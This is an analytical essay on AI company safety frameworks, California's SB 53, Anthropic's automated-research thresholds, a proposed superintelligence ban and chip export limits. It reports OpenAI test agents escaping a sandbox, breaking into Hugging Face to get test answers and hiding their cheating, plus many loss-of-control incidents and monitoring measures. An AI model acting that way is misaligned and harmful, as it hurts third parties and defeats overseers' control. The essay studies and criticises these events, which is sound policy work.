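The Midas Project's reading follows the framework's table of thresholds. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by an appendix reference and "for large-scale internal deployment". The entry does not mention autonomy.

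OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that they are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In OpenAI's view, the requirement did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked that autonomy.

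The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. OpenAI warns there that a model that has long-range autonomy and could also bypass sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI treats this description as a condition for the safeguard in the next column, which makes some sense because the safeguard exists to address the risk. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also supports OpenAI's reading, because it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for models that are High or Critical in any category.

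But the column on safeguards has its own qualifiers, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment". The drafters could have made autonomy a condition there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after reading the documents that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, although OpenAI's account of what it intended is believable.

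### How "and" changes the coverage

OpenAI reads one condition as two, both of which must be met. Under this reading, the result for a model with High cyber capability depends on what is known about its autonomy.

| Evidence on long-range autonomy | High capability is enough (Midas Project) | High capability and autonomy (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demonstrate it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
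| Tests rule it out | Required, but the test results may satisfy the requirement | Not required |
| No reliable test exists | Required | Not required unless OpenAI judges the model autonomous |

The two readings in the second row differ less than they seem to, because an appendix to the framework lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by establishing that a model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously. Even if High capability alone triggers the requirement, OpenAI can meet it for a model that lacks this autonomy by presenting the evidence in a safeguards report, which its Safety Advisory Group would review.

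The third row describes GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it. But the framework sets no threshold score or duration for autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

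OpenAI had partly created this problem in 2025, when it rewrote the framework. Under the old version, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy". The new version made long-range autonomy a research category, which OpenAI studies but doesn't have to measure for each deployment. OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how autonomy could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. thezvi objected at the time that autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and belonged among the tracked categories. Long-range autonomy was the only ability in the sentence that OpenAI had stopped tracking, and on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard now depended on it.

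The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed, so OpenAI's conclusion was a defensible guess. The OpenAI system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the simulated networks, and US government testers saw the model continue to make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints when it was supposed to work alone.

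However, the company applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out the necessary cyber skills, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

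The two definitions also overlap. A model can count as High by automating cyber operations from beginning to end, and a model that can do this without direction is very close to having long-range autonomy. A model can also count as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which need not involve long independent work. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out either capability, which makes it harder to see how it ruled out long-range autonomy.

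If High capability alone was enough, OpenAI would have struggled to comply. It was already monitoring how its staff used Codex, its coding agent, and said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But this monitoring happened after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement over this release seems to have followed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the law requires little, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have added "and long-range autonomy" to the column on safeguards before it released the model. That would have drawn some criticism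 but removed most of the legal doubt.

### A separate framework for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The top two cyber tiers in OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level. In the new framework, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not mention halting development at the top cyber tier. The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, for risks from circumventing oversight, only "in some cases" to models it uses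 internally. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. The top one describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work autonomously for extended periods.

The change probably makes it harder to use SB 53 against OpenAI for breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework. The state could respond that OpenAI itself says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI's reason for separating them is fair, because a company that can be fined for every voluntary promise will make fewer of them. But the voluntary document contains the stronger commitments on unreleased models, and the next dispute was about such a model.

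### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, identified the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their cyber skills, and Hugging Face concluded that the models broke in to try to get the answers to the test.

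According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 AI agents, which are copies of the models that use tools with little human direction. The agents reached five customer datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

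This fits the framework's definition of long-range autonomy well. The definition's example is a cyberattack without human direction, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The definition refers to the ability of "a model", but it is a weak objection that hundreds of agents achieved this together, because an agent is a running copy of a model and OpenAI can start as many copies as its computers allow.

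GPT-5.6 Sol had High capability in cybersecurity. If the models also had long-range autonomy, both conditions for the misalignment safeguards were met, and OpenAI's February reading no longer helped the company. Johnston asked Nolan, "where are the safeguards now".

OpenAI could still have argued that the test fell outside the framework's wording, though it does not seem to have done so. The framework requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", which it does not define, and a test is arguably not a deployment. The distinction affected what OpenAI monitored. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The test that led to the break-in was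 presumably one of the runs with too little monitoring. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

### Did the models reach the Critical level?

Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

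The definition has two alternative triggers. The first requires a model to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The agents exploited at least one unknown flaw without human help. But one attack on one company does not show that they could do the same to many systems, and a platform for sharing AI models may not be a "critical" system in the way a power grid is.

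Johnston, who thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws in this case may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Read literally, the phrase would also exclude a model that could find only the most devastating flaws, because it could not find minor ones, so OpenAI presumably meant "up to and including the most severe". Either way, an incident can hardly prove that a model meets the threshold, because an attacker exploits only the flaws it needs.

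The second trigger fits much better. It covers a model that, told only what to achieve, can plan a "novel" attack on "hardened" targets and carry it out from start to finish. The agents had a test to complete, worked out their own way to get the answers, and carried it out. OpenAI does not define "novel", but elsewhere in the same table it gives attacks involving "novel zero-days" (previously unknown flaws) as an example of novel operations.

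The framework does not define "hardened" either. A major technology company that stores other people's software should count as a hardened target, though the particular systems involved may not have been well protected. It is less clear that OpenAI's sandbox counts. California's complaint calls this test environment "flawed and exploitable", which supports the claim that OpenAI was careless but weakens the claim that its models defeated strong defences.

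The incident therefore strongly supports a Critical rating under the second trigger but only weakly under the first. Either trigger is enough for the rating, but OpenAI decides whether to assign it. In July, OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, saying that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a partial answer, stating that the company had assessed "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not separately mention the unreleased model that had taken part in the break-in, or explain which part of the Critical definition the attack failed to meet.

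### Astra and the promise to halt

The same announcement concerned a different model, Astra, which OpenAI was still developing and which was not involved in the break-in. After new internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical cyber capability.

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it had not updated the framework, and it did not stop all work on Astra. It paused the activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and evaluation.

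On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

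OpenAI could defend this partial halt by arguing that failing to rule out a Critical capability is not the same as finding one, or that the new controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify, so development could resume wherever they were in place. The first argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High because it could not rule High out. OpenAI even presents this kind of caution in its Frontier Governance Framework as an example of how it assesses risk. The second argument is better, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a "Critical standard" under that name, so outsiders cannot check whether the controls meet it.

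The measures were substantial, and a literal halt might have been worse for safety because OpenAI could not have finished testing Astra, or trained it to behave better, without running it. The fault lies more in the 2025 promise, which made no exception for safety work and referred to a standard that nobody had written.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published the new version yet. The rewrite could settle whether "in conjunction with" is a condition, which OpenAI promised in February to settle, and whether a test counts as internal deployment.

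### "Critical safety incident" in California law

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
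- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Most people would call the Hugging Face break-in a loss of control, as the state does in its lawsuit. But the third category does not apply because nobody is known to have been injured. The first category concerns the theft of models, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophic risk.

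The fourth category is the only one that might fit, because it does not require an injury. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing cyber skills, so that exclusion probably would not help the company. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely getting past a weak barrier, and that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. An escape followed by an attack on an unrelated party is decent evidence of that risk, but OpenAI could answer that models seeking test answers are not close to causing 50 deaths.

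The developer makes the first decision about whether the law requires it to report an incident. OpenAI has an internal response plan for investigating incidents and making that decision. Whether OpenAI reported the break-in under SB 53 does not seem to be public.

The narrow definition matters more for incidents that never made the news. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them unless they involved an injury or a kind of deception covered by the law. The attorney general learned the total only after opening an investigation and issuing subpoenas, and complains that OpenAI still refuses to provide details of all the incidents.

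Requiring an injury is a poor way to separate serious incidents from trivial ones when the danger lies in computer systems. Legislators had some reason to require one, because agents often overstep small limits, such as by opening the wrong file, and an office that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. But a better definition would include any loss of control in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in and leave out most minor incidents inside a developer's own sandbox.

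### The state's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support that claim, though its case does not depend on one.

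Under the older laws, the state does not have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident, that a model was Critical, or that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 binds OpenAI to follow. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but as part of a broader claim that the company misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. A promise can be misleading under consumer law whichever framework it appears in.

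The remedies are also broader. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. Those penalties can reach $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 per violation for each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests models would probably matter far more than either penalty.

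OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

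"Unfair" and "public nuisance" are much looser standards than anything in SB 53. They let the state act on an event that its AI law does not describe. OpenAI can fairly object that it could not have known in advance from either term how strong a sandbox had to be or how closely it had to watch a test. A judge will have to work that out after the event, and OpenAI's published promises will probably be the most precise guide available.

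## Automated AI research and superintelligence

After the Hugging Face break-in, critics could compare a real event with OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability. AI companies had no comparable event to work from when they wrote their thresholds for AI that does AI research. They were trying to describe recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more. If the loop ran fast enough, new capabilities could arrive before anyone had tested the previous ones or built safeguards for them.

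By November 2026 Anthropic's models were improving so quickly that outsiders disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A bill in Congress to ban "superintelligence" raised a related problem, because most people use that word for something that does not exist yet.

### Three companies' thresholds

The frameworks describe the category by whether AI could replace researchers, by how much it speeds up progress, or by both.

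| Framework | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | "Double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
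| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A company can test whether a model can replace its researchers by giving the model real research problems and comparing its work with theirs. To measure whether progress is speeding up, it can track a capability index over time and check whether it rises faster. OpenAI's High level is harder to measure because it uses 2024 as the baseline, and few researchers would now agree to work for months with 2024 tools to provide a comparison.

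The speed thresholds also differ. A lab whose models improved at 1.9 times the old pace would be just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. It might well be above Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. It split this threshold in two on 31 March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level required a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency.

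If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what it would have had to explain if the model had crossed the level.

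Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a threshold for entry-level work. The threshold is now met only if a model can replace Anthropic's entire research staff, including its most senior people, or if progress doubles.

The February rewrite described the doubling as two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the growth of AI capabilities. The policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and efficiency also improves threefold, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Two such years in one would be

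9 × 9 = 81,

so "double the rate" means an 81-fold scale-up, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic took the view that even a fourfold gain in productivity does not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns.

In July Anthropic also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose good research ideas became so scarce that progress would have halved, but AI tools kept it at its old pace. AI would have doubled progress relative to what would have happened without it, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that this trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But half of the lab's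 progress would then depend on AI, and the lab would have a lot to lose if the AI were unreliable. The policy covers that danger under a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it would have had under the original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Now Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if one careful company pauses alone, the least careful companies will determine how fast AI development proceeds.

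In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a model is about to cross. Anthropic's changes partly support his prediction. In April and July, the company ruled out two readings under which it would have crossed the threshold sooner. It published both changes with its reasons, though, and the new wording is clearer. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release.

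### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic had trouble applying even the simpler test. Most of its autonomy evaluations had become too easy by the time of Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

A sample of 16 can miss a minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would have missed them all about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). In its original review, the independent evaluator METR (2026) also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR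 agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

By August Anthropic had a better measure of whether a model could replace its researchers. In its CoBench test, a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. CoBench measures debugging more than the ability to choose what to research, so a model might reach 85% and still be a poor substitute for a senior scientist. Anthropic also judged the released Opus 5 to be "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Its conclusion about replacement therefore looks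 sound.

### Has progress doubled?

The speed test is much closer to being met. In its public risk report of August 2026, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

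METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under the threshold's wording, plausibility is enough for the claim that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself. A company that considers a doubling possible but unlikely can so say that it has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI applied a more cautious standard in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out. By that standard, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold in July.

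METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's capability index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from other developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

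METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the real acceleration is larger than 1.9. If progress was unusually fast during part of the earlier period, comparing current progress with that part would give a smaller number.

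How much of the acceleration AI caused is also uncertain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. But the policy does not require AI to have doubled progress by itself, so 80% easily counts as "substantial".

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On the test of replacement, however, METR (2026) thinks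 it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research.

METR's numbers are too uncertain to prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they make it hard to confidently say that it hasn't. Outsiders cannot determine much more, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but the redactions leave Anthropic as the only party that can both see all the evidence and decide what it means.

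Anthropic calls the doubling a "potential early warning" of an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, so crossing the threshold would not mean that this scale-up had happened. The policy gives ninefold as an example of a normal year's scale-up. At that rate, the feared event would fit roughly 3 to 10 years of normal scale-up into one year.

### Code is not progress

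The result depends heavily on what one measures. The table gives five measures of how far AI has changed work at Anthropic.

| Measure | Result | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% | Does not measure speed |
| Code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Yes |
| A researcher's effective output | More than 2 times | Yes |
| Capability index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Nearly |
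| Capability index, all developers' models | 1.4 times the earlier rate | No |

The first figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The second is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The third is a calculation by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, who assumes that the code is as good as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

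AI can write a lot of code without speeding up research much, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time, and choosing ideas and waiting for experiments take the other 60%. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 0.60 + 0.40/8 = 0.65 of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

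In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A rule that defined automated AI research by the share of code AI writes would have covered Google DeepMind, but one that defined it by the pace of progress would not.

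Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. Both statements could be true if AI is making up for a slowdown from other causes, which is the case that Anthropic's July amendment excludes.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and begun to review models. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison.

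Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. Under the first, a system is superintelligent if it has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Overthrowing the US government, or merely "undermining" it, would count as disempowerment.

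The first definition does not specify which humans a system must match. If it means an ordinary adult, the leading models of 2026 almost certainly qualify, because they translate, program, solve mathematical problems and summarise legal documents at least as well as most people. If it means the best expert in each field, the models match human performance in some domains but not others, and whether they qualify depends on how many domains count as "a broad range". The words "or tasks" widen the definition, since a single job such as office administration contains dozens of tasks. A system also only has to "match" people, whereas superintelligence normally means AI far better than any human.

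Current models probably fall outside the second definition, because disempowering humanity would take much more than breaking into a company's computers. But "undermining" the government takes less, and a prosecutor might argue that a model able to disable several federal agencies' systems qualifies.

The bill also prohibits systems with listed "precursor" traits, presumably so that the ban applies before a system is too powerful to stop. Common Dreams reports that the ban would cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands. Because this criterion is about ability rather than tendency, it could cover a coding agent that has never resisted shutdown but has permission to edit the script that shuts it down. The agents in the Hugging Face attack got out of their test environment, which suggests some models can already defeat controls of this kind.

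The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The wording of the first definition strongly supports this objection. American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well limit the ban to systems that clearly surpass people. But a company deciding whether to train a model cannot count on such a ruling when its staff could go to prison. It would also have to predict the model's abilities before training it, because the bill bans development as well as deployment.

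The sponsors argue that waiting for an undisputed example would mean acting too late. Sanders argues that the heads of the major AI companies admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. The announcement of the bill cited the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the models in that attack tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Someone who thinks present systems are already dangerous would want the definition to cover some of them.

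That is a good argument for the pause, which would work without a precise definition of superintelligence. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban with prison sentences, because the bill's title suggests a ban on future machines, while its wording may cover products that hundreds of millions of people use. Congress could fix much of this by specifying whom AI systems should be compared with, such as experts in most professions, and letting the new regulator decide how to test the systems against that standard.

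### Banning self-improvement instead

Casar has since made a narrower proposal. According to Reason, he said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not cover most products, since a chatbot can match a lawyer or a doctor without helping to build its successor.

Casar's proposed ban would, however, need a definition of its own, and the dispute about Anthropic shows how hard that is to write. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR's findings have made it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. If AI "builds" a model by writing most of the code, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already doing what Casar wants to ban. If AI "builds" a model only when no human is involved, neither company is doing so, and a company could avoid the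 ban by having an employee approve each training run. A test based on the pace of progress is harder to get around, but a company would learn that it had broken the law only after the acceleration had begun.

A ban on specific conduct might work better. Congress could, for example, forbid companies from letting AI choose, run and evaluate changes to their next model without a qualified person reviewing each stage. Inspectors could use logs to check compliance. Companies might still do only token reviews, and the ban would not cover a lab whose researchers stayed in charge but used AI to work five times as fast.

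### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. A federal agency's spam filter is therefore officially called "Super Intelligence", but the same rules apply to it as before.

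The order and the Sanders–Casar bill use nearly the same word for very different categories. If the bill passed, its definition would decide what was illegal, so the order would not make spam filters illegal. But the order's new name could make a law or contract ambiguous if it used "superintelligence" without defining it. For instance, a clause forbidding a supplier to develop superintelligence might refer to machines that surpass humanity or, in the government's current vocabulary, to any AI at all.

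## Chip performance limits in US export controls

US export controls on AI chips use numerical limits instead of terms such as "superintelligence", so an engineer can usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has twice responded to new limits by designing chips to stay below them.

### Two conditions in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published that October, set the first limits. A chip needed a licence for China if it both had a processing performance of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The 600 GB/s threshold covered traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

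The Bureau now calls the first measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different formats on a comparable scale. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts. Exporters must also use the chip's speed on "dense" calculations. In its data sheets, Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros.

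Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit. The newer H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, for a TPP of 15,832. The A100's main link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s and the H100's at 900 GB/s, so both chips needed a licence.

A chip that failed either condition did not need the licence. Less computing power would have made the chips much less attractive, so Nvidia slowed the links to 400 GB/s and left the computing power for AI unchanged. It sold the modified A100 as the A800 and the modified H100 as the H800.

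Nvidia made the A800 by restricting an existing design, and the chip was public knowledge about a month after the rule. The drafters' definition also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster link, so a software lock that customers could remove would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said at the time that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

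The link matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Suppose one training step on H100s takes 80 milliseconds of computing and 20 milliseconds of exchanging data. On H800s the exchange would take 20 × 900/400 = 45 milliseconds, so the step would take 125 milliseconds instead of 100. But if the software can compute and exchange data at the same time, the exchange finishes within the 80 milliseconds of computing, and the slower link adds no time.

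### What DeepSeek trained on H800s

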